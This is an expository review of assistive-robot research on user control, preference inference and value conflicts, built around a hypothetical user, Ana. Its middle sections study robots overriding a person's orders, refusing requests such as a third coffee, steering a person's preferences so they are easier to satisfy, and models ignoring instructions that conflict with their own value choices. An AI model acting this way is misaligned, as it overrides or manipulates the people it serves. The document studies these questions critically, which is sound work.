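Collier and colleagues also let people set α themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, but the dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of trials people didn't change it during the task, so the settings are weak evidence of how much help they wanted. In a more relevant earlier study, which the paper cites, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full automation took them much less effort, but their average satisfaction was higher with manual control.

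### Who programs or steers the robot

A robot that acts on its own still follows somebody's instructions, and whose they are may affect how much control people feel they have over it. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) described four versions of the Stretch robot to 21 people aged 18 to 34 and asked how much control they would feel they had over each. The table gives the ratings predicted by the study's statistical model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

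| Robot | Predicted sense of control |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts on its own, as the user taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts on its own, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A professional operator steers it remotely | 1.4 |
| The same, if the user trusts the operator | 2.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that involving a third party lowers the sense of control more than letting the robot act on its own does. The difference is clear for remote steering, where replacing the user with an operator lowers the rating by 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 for letting the robot act as the user taught it. But when the robot acts on its own, having the manufacturer program it instead of the user lowers the rating by 1.0, about as much as autonomy does.

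The descriptions differed in other ways. The robot that the user taught came with a controller for taking over, while the manufacturer's robot could start chores without being told. People may have been responding to these details as much as to who programmed the robot.

The same people ranked the four robots for six household tasks. They mostly preferred robots that act on their own for watering plants and fetching the mail. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, the most common first choice was the robot they would steer themselves. That robot was also the clear favourite for making a snack for a child with allergies and fetching their own medicine after surgery, and the manufacturer's robot came last for both.

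If Ana felt the same way, her robot should give more weight to keeping her in control when it handles the medicine cup than when it closes a cupboard. But nobody in the study used a robot, and some people doubted they could steer one well. Someone recovering from surgery might also not want to steer a robot to the medicine cabinet.

### Control without constant commands

People may not need to steer a robot to feel in control of it. *Control Without Control* also covers WAFFLE, which adds sensor glasses to the Obi feeding robot. The robot pauses when the glasses detect chewing or talking and offers the next bite when the person seems ready. Of the 17 people who tried it, two had motor impairments. One of them said, "I'm in control of the meal". In 11 of the 15 comments about control, people said they felt in control because the robot responded to them.

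A few people still preferred to signal by opening their mouth, because that was explicit. When the glasses failed to detect chewing, the person had to watch the robot, which reduced the benefit. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such a robot has to be predictable as well as responsive. One researcher classified the comments for each system, and some authors had helped to build the two systems, so others need to check the favourable results.

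In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, six disabled people who need help with eating used an AI image generator to storyboard restaurant meals with a robot. They wanted to direct the robot without managing every movement, but felt that too much automation would restrict them. For example, the robot could raise a glass for a toast when told to, but it shouldn't start the toast.

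The six participants also wanted the robot to stay in the background, to communicate only through a beep, a light or a simple display, and to signal before it moved. One participant wanted a carer to be able to correct the robot's mistakes, because the carer would know the person's wishes and history. The participants disagreed about whether the robot should have a personality and how it should look.

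### What patients valued about being fed by a robot

Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) observed nine patients using a modified Obi, a meal-assistance robot, in a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care. The patients were aged 52 to 86, all had severe mobility problems, and each ate five snacks with the robot. Three controlled it with a button, three controlled it by looking at it and opening their mouth, and three used a version that also talked.

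The patients had very little choice. At first the robot could serve only skimmed yogurt, because custard fell off the spoon, so one patient who asked for custard was given yogurt instead. Setting up the robot usually took about 20 minutes, sometimes with more than seven people waiting in a shared room, and eating half to three quarters of a yogurt took at least another ten. The three versions made no noticeable difference to the meals. Yet in interviews the patients were very positive about the robot's effect on their autonomy and well-being.

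Company may be part of the explanation. Grandchildren who didn't usually visit came to see the robot, and a hospital director visited a patient who usually spent the day alone. An 86-year-old woman said she would like to keep eating with the robot, "with all these people". An 83-year-old man was pleased that the hospital had counted on him to take part.

Vallès-Peris and colleagues interpret this through relational autonomy, the idea that people's ability to run their own lives depends on their relationships and the support around them. On this view, the robot can increase patients' autonomy by strengthening the network of people who care for them, even if it gives them few choices. They also acknowledge the Hawthorne effect, in which people respond to the attention they get in a study. Both explanations fit the interviews, but if the attention came from the novelty, it would fade with daily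 use.

When a robot learns preferences, it may incorrectly infer that a person likes its help when she actually likes the company she has at the time. Suppose the robot feeds Ana at some meals, and she rates those meals highly because her daughter sits with her. A model that doesn't include whether anyone is with her would attribute the high ratings to robot feeding, and might recommend it for meals she eats alone. Comparing her ratings of meals with and without robot feeding, all with her daughter present, would separate the effect of the feeding from that of the company.

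### Being watched and modelled

Remote operators can make a robot more capable, but they also let a stranger see inside the home. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, more than a third of participants raised security or trust concerns about the plants and the mail, such as an operator seeing their address on a package. This is a practical problem for the humanoid cleaning robots in San Francisco, which depend on remote technicians.

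People may also object to what the robot infers about them. Participants in the social dining study agreed that the robot should learn their needs, such as how small to cut their food, and one suggested a "teaching mode" for showing the robot what they need. But they didn't want it to learn about their disabilities, and they were uncomfortable that it might infer a diagnosis. The paper recommends that robots respond to visible signs or to what the person tells them.

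But a robot can't ignore disability, because to interpret what people do, it has to take into account that Ana can't reach the high shelf or that someone's face moves little. It can store these facts as abilities ("can't reach above shoulder height", "rarely frowns") without naming a condition. This partly meets the wish, but a detailed list of abilities can make a diagnosis easy to guess. PARAssist's record of the tasks a person did alone or handed over comes close to such a list. So it also matters who can read the record and how long the robot keeps it.

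A robot shouldn't use observation to learn whether someone minds being watched. If it watches Ana for a week to find out, it has already done what she may object to. It is better for the robot to ask before its camera goes on and to treat her answer as a hard constraint on what evidence it may collect, even if it then takes longer to learn where she wants her cup.

### When adapting to a person's values increased trust

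Before 2025, researchers had mostly assumed that people benefit when a robot adopts their values. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 54 students in a computer game. Each player guided a soldier through 40 sites that might contain gunmen. At each site, a computer agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot. Sending it in protected the soldier but took about 15 seconds. The agent's reward was a weighted sum of lost health and lost time.

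One version of the agent assumed that the player's weights were the same as its own. Another learned the player's weights but used them only to predict the player's trust and choices. The third also learned them, and adopted them as its own. Learning started from an estimate based on earlier players from the same population in the first experiment, and with all weights equally likely in the second.

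| Average rating | Same weights assumed | Weights learned only | Weights adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting estimate: trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good starting estimate: intention to rely on it (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| No starting estimate: trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No starting estimate: intention to rely on it (1–7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |

When the robot started with a good estimate of the player's weights, adopting them didn't increase trust, and players were less willing to rely on that version than on the one that assumed they shared its weights. Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the robot less predictable. When the robot started without an estimate, adopting the player's weights increased trust and reduced players' workload. Players also accepted about 36 of the 40 recommendations, compared with 28 for the version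 that assumed shared weights. Their game scores did not improve significantly in either experiment.

A good starting estimate was easy to get here because the earlier players were so similar to the new ones. An estimate based on healthy students would probably fit Ana much less well, so she would have more to gain from a home robot that adapts to her.

In a companion paper, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the same four researchers simulated different levels of danger. A mismatch in values reduced trust a little when threats were rare, but a lot when they were common. The paper also reports results from 24 people, but these are the second experiment's results, so they don't count as separate support.

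In the simulations, a robot that matched a very cautious person's values exactly could also lose that person's trust. The robot maximised the expected reward, while the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome. Suppose carrying Ana's tea slowly lowers the reward by 1 point, and carrying it fast leads to a spill 5% of the time, which lowers the reward by 30 points. The slow trip is better by half a point on average. But on 19 mornings out of 20 the fast trip would have gone fine, so Ana may think the robot is slow for no reason. Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none. The robot could also tell Ana why it is going slowly.

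### Who took part

Only 17 of the 187 people in these experiments, surveys and observations had a known impairment: the six diners, the nine hospital patients and two of the people who tried WAFFLE. Five of the six diners were women, and all lived in the United States. The hospital study excluded people with dementia. Canal and colleagues chose healthy adults because they considered their robots too immature for people in care homes and worried about causing them stress.

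Results from people who don't need help could mislead in either direction. Someone who can put on their own jacket gives up little by letting a robot do it for five minutes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such people may also be less tolerant of a robot's mistakes, while someone who would otherwise depend on a carer may feel in control even if the robot is somewhat unreliable. These results are therefore more useful for choosing a reward function's features than for setting their weights.

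### Adding control to the reward function

The simplest way to include control is to add a term for the steps that the person does:

R = w·φ + c·o

w·φ is the usual weighted sum of features. The list o has a 1 for each step that Ana does herself and a 0 for each step that the robot does, and the list c gives the value to her of doing each step herself.

Suppose each minute lowers the reward by 0.5 points, a spill lowers it by 4, and Ana values pouring her own milk at 2 points. The times and chances are invented.

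| Plan | Minutes | Chance of a spill | Reward without control | Reward with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot pours | 1 | 0% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ana pours from the carton | 3 | 30% | −2.7 | −0.7 |
| The robot fills a small jug and Ana pours from it | 2 | 2% | −1.1 | 0.9 |

The jug is the best plan when the term for control is included, but without that term the robot should pour, because that is fastest and never causes a spill. A robot that considered only the first two plans would still pour the milk itself, even if it knew exactly how much Ana likes pouring. It therefore needs to generate plans that divide a task between itself and Ana, as well as plans in which one of them does everything.

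The value of doing a step can also be zero or negative. One of the hospital patients, a man of 74, was content for other people to feed him and mainly wanted them to be comfortable while they did it. If a designer gives independence a high value for everyone, the robot will leave him steps that he is content for others to do. The value can also vary for the same person. If Ana's arm is tired in the evening and pouring is worth less than about 0.6 points to her, the robot should pour. It could learn this value by asking her to choose between plans that differ only in who pours, although each question also takes effort.

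This term still doesn't record who made the decision. Ana may be happy for the robot to pour the milk if she asked it to, but annoyed if it starts without her, even though the milk ends up in the same bowl. To tell these cases apart, the robot has to track who started each step and include that as a feature. The assistance game can represent this because its reward can depend on both the person's actions and the state of the world. Most robot benchmarks leave it out because they count the tasks that the robot completes, so they would treat the task as unfinished if the robot handed Ana the jug to pour herself.

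## Which of a person's preferences to follow when they conflict

A robot that gives weight to Ana's control over her own life still has to decide which of her wishes to follow when they conflict. One afternoon she asks for a third coffee, but a month ago she told the robot to keep her to two a day because she was sleeping badly. She has also just started taking ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that slows the breakdown of caffeine, so her usual amount could make her heart race. The robot has the leaflet with this warning, but Ana hasn't read it.

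| Standard | Evidence | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| What she says now | "Another coffee, please" | A third coffee |
| What her conduct reveals | She drinks decaf just as happily when someone hands it to her | Either coffee or decaf |
| What she would want if informed | She usually follows advice about her medicines | Decaf |
| What she decided earlier | "Keep me to two" | No third coffee |
| What is good for her | A pharmacist's advice about this antibiotic | Less caffeine, perhaps less than two cups |

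The robot can only guess Ana's informed preference, even though that seems the obvious one to follow. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that she would choose decaf if she knew about the interaction. If it brings decaf without telling her, it has, by its own estimate, a 30% chance of being wrong. If it tells her about the warning and asks what she wants, it doesn't have to guess. Her two-cup rule is also based on old information, because she set it before she started the antibiotic.

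The harder case is when Ana hears the warning and says, "I know, but I want it anyway." What she says now then matches her informed preference, but both conflict with her rule and perhaps with her health. What the robot should do depends largely on whether she meant "remind me if I go over two" or "don't give me a third even if I beg," which the robot could have asked when she set the rule. It also matters that she needs the robot's help. If the coffee is on a high shelf, a refusal would only inconvenience someone who could reach it, but it stops Ana from having any.

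### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that treats them as evidence of the person's preferences. In the paper's assistance game, the person orders an action at every step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The second robot estimates the person's weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best according to that estimate.

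If its model of the person is correct, a robot that infers the person's preferences from their orders and acts optimally on them never has a lower expected reward than one that always obeys. It can still follow an order, so it does something else only when that has a higher expected reward. Milli and colleagues also proved that this robot always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot eventually gains over the obedient one, but it learns more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence.

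Suppose Ana chooses her afternoon drink by pressing "decaf" or "regular". One of the two is always better for her by 1 point, the robot starts with even odds on which it is, and β is 1. She presses "decaf" on four days and "regular" on the fifth. Each press multiplies the odds of the drink she chose by 2.7, so after all five the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of decaf. On average, bringing decaf on the fifth day is about 0.9 points better for her than obeying the press for regular.

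The model behind this argument doesn't let the robot ask a question, although "Did you mean regular?" would probably be better than overriding Ana. The reward also leaves out any value she places on being obeyed. If she values having her order followed at 1 point, obeying is worth slightly more than the 0.9 points the robot expects to gain by correcting her.

In simulations with ten features and ten possible actions, a robot whose model of the person included irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have but still did better than the obedient robot. A robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than the obedient robot.

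Misjudging β can also mislead the best inferring robot. It doesn't change how a simpler robot ranks actions if that robot ignores its starting probabilities and picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. A different β only rescales those weights. This holds only if people follow the noisy-rational model for some value of β.

The simpler robot can also detect missing features. Milli and colleagues had it obey the first ten orders and check whether it would have chosen each ordered action after hearing only that order. A robot with the right features should almost always choose the ordered action, so if this robot often wouldn't, it keeps obeying.

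For example, suppose the only feature for coffee in the robot's model is the amount. More coffee is either always better or always worse in this model, so either a full cup or no coffee will score at least as high as half a cup. When Ana asks for half a cup, a robot that relies on this model will override her and bring a full one. But she asked for half because she can't lift a full cup, and the model has no feature for whether she can lift it. In the simulations, the version with the check did better than the version without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

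The third coffee is a different problem, because Ana's mistake isn't random. She will keep asking for coffee until someone tells her about the antibiotic, and a robot that learns only from her orders will become more and more certain that she wants it. To correct the mistake, the robot needs a model of what she believes as well as what she wants.

### When an instruction rests on a false picture of the robot

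People can also be wrong about what the robot will do. Ana might ask for coffee without worrying about her medicine because she assumes that the robot would warn her. In that case, her request doesn't show that she accepts the risk.

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) developed a method for a related problem, in which a person describes a plan that the robot can't carry out. In their example, someone asks for tea and tells a robot that can't climb to go up a ladder for good tea leaves. If the robot ignored the plan, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard because they are closest.

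Their method separates the person's goal from the plan. Suppose Ana tells her robot to climb a stool and get the good tea from the high shelf, not realising that its arm can reach:

1. The program simulates the plan in a model of what Ana believes the robot can do. In the expected result, the tea is ready, it is the good tea, and the robot has used the stool.
2. It assumes that her true goal is some part of this result. If the robot can achieve everything in it, the program finds a plan that does so and asks nothing.
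3. Otherwise, it estimates how likely each fact is to be part of her goal. A fact is more likely if it would explain why she chose a longer plan than necessary.
4. It asks about the most useful facts first. It stops when it finds a plan that must satisfy her, or when she says she needs something the robot can't do.

For the third step, the program compares the length of Ana's plan with the length of the shortest plan that would make tea and also achieve the fact:

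P(fact is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × difference in length)

Suppose her plan has five steps, while making tea from the nearest leaves would take three. Getting the good tea would also take five steps in her model, so the difference is zero and the score is 1. A fact that the three-step plan would achieve anyway has a difference of 2 and, with β = 1, a score of 0.14. But using the stool also takes five steps and so scores 1 too, so the program may have to ask whether she cares about using it.

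The tea example took an average of 4.2 questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, the program needed no questions because the robot could achieve everything the person expected. In the other 12, the average ranged from 2.6 to 29.3 questions. That was fewer than asking about every fact, but 29 questions would be far too many for a task as simple as making tea.

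No people took part, and the researchers created the false beliefs by randomly deleting parts of the robot's own model. The program also had full access to those beliefs, whereas Ana's robot would have to infer them. The idea is still useful. A robot that can't follow an instruction should look for the purpose behind it before refusing or doing the minimum.

### Whether preferences are the right target

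So far, the question has been which preference to follow. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences shouldn't be the ultimate target at all. Tan Zhi-Xuan, the first author, also led the work on CLIPS. The paper makes several arguments that matter for an assistive robot:

- People form preferences from their values and reasons. Ana wants fewer coffees because she wants to sleep, so the rule loses its point if coffee turns out not to be what keeps her awake.
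- Some values have no fixed exchange rate. Ana may be unable to rank living alone against living more safely with other people, and no set of weights can represent a ranking that doesn't exist.
- Preferences change over time, and nothing in a theory of satisfying them determines whether the older or the newer ones should count.
- Behaviour doesn't fully reveal preferences. The same actions can come from someone who is good at getting what they want or from someone who wants the opposite and always chooses badly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably rule out the second.

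According to the paper, a reward function can work for a narrow task where people will trade their values off against each other, such as buying groceries. Choosing between two breakfast plans is probably similar. But a robot that helps with someone's whole day must also make choices where no such trade-off exists.

Tan and colleagues propose that general assistants follow the norms of a good assistant's role, and that everyone affected should help set those norms. They suggest that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants and doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people.

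Under these norms, the robot should tell Ana about the antibiotic and remind her of her rule, and it shouldn't secretly bring decaf. The norms are less clear about what it should do if she still wants the coffee. Respect for her autonomy favours bringing it, but if her values take priority over her immediate request, the robot might refuse for the sake of her sleep.

A defender of preferences can therefore reply that the norms don't remove the conflict. To know whether Ana values sleep more than coffee, the robot still needs evidence of what she would prefer after thinking about it with the right information. A preference model could also include her wishes about her own wishes, such as wanting not to act on a craving. Following preferences also protects people from carers and designers who think they know best, and who could otherwise refuse someone coffee against their wishes and call it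 good care.

Tan and colleagues agree that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences, but they separate this from learning how to help. The two views therefore disagree less about everyday service than about cases where someone's preferences are confused, harmful or unfairly formed. Norms help in those cases by limiting what a robot may do while it is unsure. But the more a norm allows the robot to override a clear and informed request, the more it matters who wrote the norm.

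### Preferences shaped by poor care

Suppose Ana spent several years in a care home where staff woke everyone at six and never asked when they wanted breakfast. She now tells her robot that six is fine. The request is clear and she knows she could choose another time, but she may want so little because she learned not to expect more.

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) called such wishes adaptive preferences, after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argued that the fox's preference can't justify keeping the grapes out of reach, because the fox stopped wanting them only when it couldn't get them. He was objecting to the view that only satisfying wants matters, which implies that keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey notes that Elster denied that these preferences are autonomous,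 but that few writers completely dismiss their moral weight.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made related arguments about poverty and oppression. Sen argued that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well a life is going, because someone hungry and ill can still report high satisfaction after learning to take pleasure in "small mercies" (quoted in Robeyns, *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, LibreTexts). Nussbaum, who wrote *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), judges preferences against a list of capabilities, things that people should be able to do and be. She considers a preference adaptive if injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit leads someone not to want an item on the list.

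An adaptive preference has changed, so correcting the robot's model of the person's abilities won't bring back the old one. By contrast, Ana's preference had stayed the same when she left the bowls on the counter because she couldn't reach the shelf, and the robot misread it.

But the idea can also become an excuse for ignoring people. Robeyns describes three mistakes that the philosopher Serene Khader warns about. An observer may blame someone's psychology when the real problem is a lack of options, misread a reasonable trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life that looks unfamiliar. The 74-year-old man in the Barcelona study who was content for others to feed him might have given up on eating by himself, or he might have cared more about other things. It isn't self-deception when someone with a progressive illness works hard to enjoy what they can still do.

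Khader proposes exploring the preference with the person instead of overriding it. A robot could offer Ana breakfast at nine for a week and then ask which time she prefers. If she still chooses six, there is little reason to doubt her preference. Asking her only on the first day would be a weaker test because she wouldn't have tried a later breakfast yet.

### Preferences the robot changes

A week of later breakfasts, or anything else the robot does repeatedly, might also change what Ana wants. This is a problem if the robot tries to maximise her satisfaction, because changing her preferences may be easier than satisfying them.

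Suppose Ana likes pouring her milk from a small jug, and doing so is worth 0.5 points to her at each breakfast. If the robot pours instead, she loses 2 points a day for the first week, then gets used to it and gains 1 point a day. Pouring it herself gives her more points over 30 breakfasts (15 against 9) but fewer over 60 (30 against 39). A robot that plans more than 42 breakfasts ahead will therefore take over the pouring, even though Ana doesn't want it to when it starts.

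*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies such cases by letting the reward function change along with the state of the world. It compares eight standards for judging what an AI system does. The table shows how each would apply to Ana.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Ana on each day, as she is that day | Rewards changing her into someone easier to please |
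| Final | Ana at the end | Ignores every objection she had before she changed |
| Initial | Ana at the start | Can hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Ana as she would have become without the robot | Gives up on helping her change for the better |
| Constrained real-time | Ana on each day, but the robot may not alter how her preferences develop | May leave the robot with almost nothing it can do |
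| Myopic | Ana now, with no planning ahead | Can still change her by accident, and makes the robot less capable |
| Privileged | One version of Ana that someone has chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose that version |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version of Ana that could exist, each of which must find the robot's plan at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only plan that qualifies |

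Under the initial standard, the robot could never take over the jug, because 60 breakfasts at −2 points each come to −120. It could take over even sooner under the final standard than under the real-time standard, because the final standard counts Ana's unhappy first week as if she had enjoyed it.

Following a person's initial preferences doesn't always prevent change, though. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial wish will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he is.

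A designer also can't tell from the numbers whether a change is good. Suppose the robot instead encourages Ana to exercise her weak arm, and she dislikes the exercise for a week and then enjoys it. The scores could be the same as when the robot takes over pouring the milk, but many people would approve of the exercise and object to the robot taking over the pouring. The two cases differ in how the robot influences her and whether she agreed to it, so a designer has to judge those separately from the scores.

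In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks it to ignore that instruction. Ana's coffee rule raises the same problem, because the initial standard favours refusing the coffee while the real-time standard favours bringing it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single best standard. The problem remains even when they assume that the system already knows every possible reward function and how it changes. But they note that people often help each other acceptably without a complete theory. An assistive robot could reasonably start by getting Ana's agreement before trying to change a habit, keeping the trial short, and letting her stop it at any time.

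### Past and present wishes in dementia

Asking for agreement works less well if the person can't understand or remember the choice. Suppose that, years later, Ana has dementia. She has been a vegetarian for forty years and once wrote that she never wanted to eat meat again. Now she sees ham on a visitor's plate, asks for some and clearly enjoys it. A robot that treats her diet as a hard constraint will refuse her meat every day, and she will be upset each time without knowing why.

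The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave priority to past wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good by the person's own standards. His main example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. He imagined that, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease. Dworkin argued that respect for her autonomy required following the document, even though she now enjoyed her life. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their values, and Margo no longer had that ability. By this reasoning, the robot shouldn't give Ana the ham.

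The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin thought about whether their lives form a coherent whole. People who make such decisions in advance may also know little about living with dementia, which can leave them unable to reconsider. Dresser therefore gave priority to the interests of the person as she is now, so on her view Ana should get the ham.

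The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even when they can no longer plan how to act on those values. If so, the robot shouldn't assume that everything Ana wants now is a passing impulse. She may no longer care about being vegetarian, or she may care as much as ever and not realise that ham is meat. Telling her that it is meat, in simple words and more than once, could help to show which is true.

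Dworkin's answer is more convincing if Ana foresaw this situation and wrote "even if I ask for meat later", while Dresser's is more convincing if following the old wish makes Ana miserable every day and she shows no sign of still holding it. Meat-free ham might satisfy both wishes, but a robot that let her believe it was meat would be deceiving her.

### Article 12 of the UN disability convention

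The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. Article 12 requires countries to recognise that disabled people have the same legal capacity as others, including the right to make their own legally valid decisions. Countries must also give them access to the support they need to use that capacity, and have safeguards to ensure respect for their "rights, will and preferences".

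The phrase "best interpretation of will and preferences" comes from a 2014 comment by the UN committee that monitors the convention, not from Article 12 itself. The committee held that if others can't establish what a person wants after significant efforts, they should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on their own view of the person's best interests.

The convention binds only countries, but a robot's designer could adopt the same order of steps. The robot would first try other ways of communicating with Ana, such as using pictures, asking shorter questions or trying another time of day. If those failed, it would use her past decisions, values and present reactions to estimate what she wants. This resembles inverse planning, except that the evidence may span decades and come from a time when she wanted different things.

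One objection is that will and preferences can conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed treating a person's will as their deeper, lasting commitments and giving it priority over present preferences that contradict it. In Ana's case, his proposal gives an answer like Dworkin's. Someone who agrees with Dresser could reply that her repeated requests are now the best evidence of what she wants.

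Another objection is that whoever interprets the evidence can bring in their own view of what is good for Ana. A robot's probabilities can make this harder to notice, because the arithmetic is correct even when the designer's assumptions determine the result. Suppose a designer treats Ana's written wish as 20 to 1 evidence that she wouldn't want ham, and each request for ham as 2 to 1 evidence that she would. After four requests, the odds still favour refusing by 20 to 16, but after the fifth they favour giving her the ham by 32 to 20. If the designer instead treats her requests as symptoms of dementia with no value as evidence, the robot will refuse however many times she asks.

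Critics also worry that the committee's approach would leave some people in serious danger without protection. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, both stated that they understood it to allow others to make decisions for a person in some circumstances. The worry about danger is much stronger when someone refuses life-saving treatment than when they want a slice of ham. It would be reasonable to require far better evidence before a robot helps with something dangerous and irreversible.

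### How current models choose between values

Even if everyone agreed on which of Ana's values should come first, the robot would still have to choose actions that follow that order. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can do this, using 8,707 generated images of household scenes and 59,612 possible robot actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crying. The robot could clean the floor, which puts safety first, or comfort her.

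Han, Kim and Jo tested ten open models used in robotics. When the models chose freely, they tended to favour safety and accommodate people's routines. They chose actions that protected privacy or sensitive information less often than one would expect from the available options. A robot with these tendencies might enter a bathroom to check on someone who would rather have privacy.

The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The table compares cases where that value matched the model's own choice with cases where it didn't.

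| Requested value | Correct choices, lowest to highest model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the model's own choice | 65–80% | about 35% |
| Conflicts with the model's own choice | 13–25% | about 20% |

When the instruction conflicted with their own choice, the models did about as well as random guessing. This was only partly because they misunderstood the actions. Even when a model could identify the value behind an action, it followed the conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time. If Ana told a robot using one of these models to put her privacy ahead of her safety, she couldn't rely on it to do so.

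The study's results don't show how models weigh autonomy. The researchers used autonomy to help generate the possible actions, but the main results group the actions under ten other norms. One of these, following the owner's commands, covers only 3.6% of the actions. Language models also wrote the scenes and labeled the value each action served, so a choice counts as "correct" when it matches those labels. The study didn't test closed models such as GPT or Gemini, which may follow such instructions better.

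Training one of the smallest models on 70% of the benchmark raised its accuracy on conflicting instructions in new scenes from 18% to 78%. On a test about values outside robotics, its score rose only from 48% to 54%. In all these tests, the instruction named the value to put first, whereas the robot in Ana's kitchen would often have to infer it from a request for coffee.

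## Whose preferences to follow when several people are affected

Other people also care what Ana's robot does. Her daughter wants her to be safe, and her carer wants the morning visit to go smoothly. The assistance game has only one principal, so if their preferences should count too, the robot needs a rule for combining them with Ana's. The choice of rule can change what the robot does even when it has learned everyone's preferences exactly.

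### Who has a claim and why

| Person or organisation | Ground for a claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care recipient | The robot acts on her body and in her home, and she depends on it | Ana wants to pour her own tea |
| Relatives | They give unpaid care and deal with accidents | Her daughter would have to look after her if she scalded herself |
| Paid carers | The flat is their workplace | The carer doesn't want the robot to film her |
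| Clinicians | They know the health risks and have professional duties | A nurse wants Ana to walk more |
| Owner or payer | They paid for the robot and may take it back | A health authority lends Ana a robot so that she can live at home |
| Maker | It may have to pay for injuries | The company stops the robot from carrying boiling water |
| Visitors | The robot may record them | A neighbour doesn't want the robot to store her conversation |

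Each ground gives a person a say in some decisions but not others. Because the carer works in the flat, she should have a say in whether the robot films her, but not in what Ana eats. A nurse's knowledge is a reason to believe the nurse about health risks. The robot can use that knowledge to predict how a plan would affect Ana without giving any weight to what the nurse wants Ana to do.

The people who look after someone may also misjudge what that person wants. *What a healthcare worker wants, what a disabled person needs* (Jayaraman, Cruz-Sandoval et al., 2024) describes sessions in which people designed their own assistive robots. Five people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment mostly wanted an active robot that would support their independence and help them learn things and make decisions. Eight care professionals mostly imagined a more passive robot for physical care and company.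 In separate sessions about emergency departments, nine health workers were very positive about technology for assessing cancer pain, but the two patients didn't want it because their pain management had gone well. These groups are tiny, but if Ana's carer tells the robot what Ana would like, the robot should treat that as evidence of her preference, not as the preference itself.

### Three ways to serve tea

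Suppose the robot knows how much each person values three ways of serving Ana's tea:

| Plan | Ana | Daughter | Carer | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana pours it herself | 10 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| The robot serves it | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| The robot serves it and locks the kettle away | 0 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 0 |

Each plan wins under at least one reasonable rule. A robot that adds up the scores will lock the kettle away. A robot that takes a majority vote will do the same, because the daughter and the carer both rank that plan first. A robot that maximizes the worst-off person's score will serve the tea and leave the kettle out. If the robot leaves the decision to Ana, she will pour.

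The sum also depends on the scale of each person's scores. If we double Ana's scores to 20, 12 and 0, the sums become 23, 22 and 17, and the robot lets her pour. Her ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps between her scores haven't changed. As with the breakfast plans, the robot can't tell from her choices which scale is right.

A designer could rescale everyone's scores so that each person's worst plan gets 0 and their best gets 1. The sums would then be 1, 1.6 and 2, and the robot would lock the kettle away. But rescaling assumes that the tea matters equally to all three people, although only one of them is drinking it.

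The worst-case rule has a similar problem, because it compares how well off people are. If we add 10 points to each of Ana's scores, the sum still selects the same plan, but the worst-case rule switches to the locked kettle, because that plan's lowest score is 8, compared with 1 and 5 for the others. A vote avoids such comparisons, but it ignores how strongly people feel. Ana loses 10 points when the vote goes against her, and the other people gain 8 and 6.

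The daughter's scores may also be partly about Ana's interests. Suppose she gives the locked kettle a 9 because she thinks it is best for her mother. If Ana's own scores already account for the risk of burns, the sum counts that risk twice, or three times if the carer thinks the same way. Ronald Dworkin called wishes about how other people should live "external preferences" and objected to adding them up because this counts some people's interests more than once.

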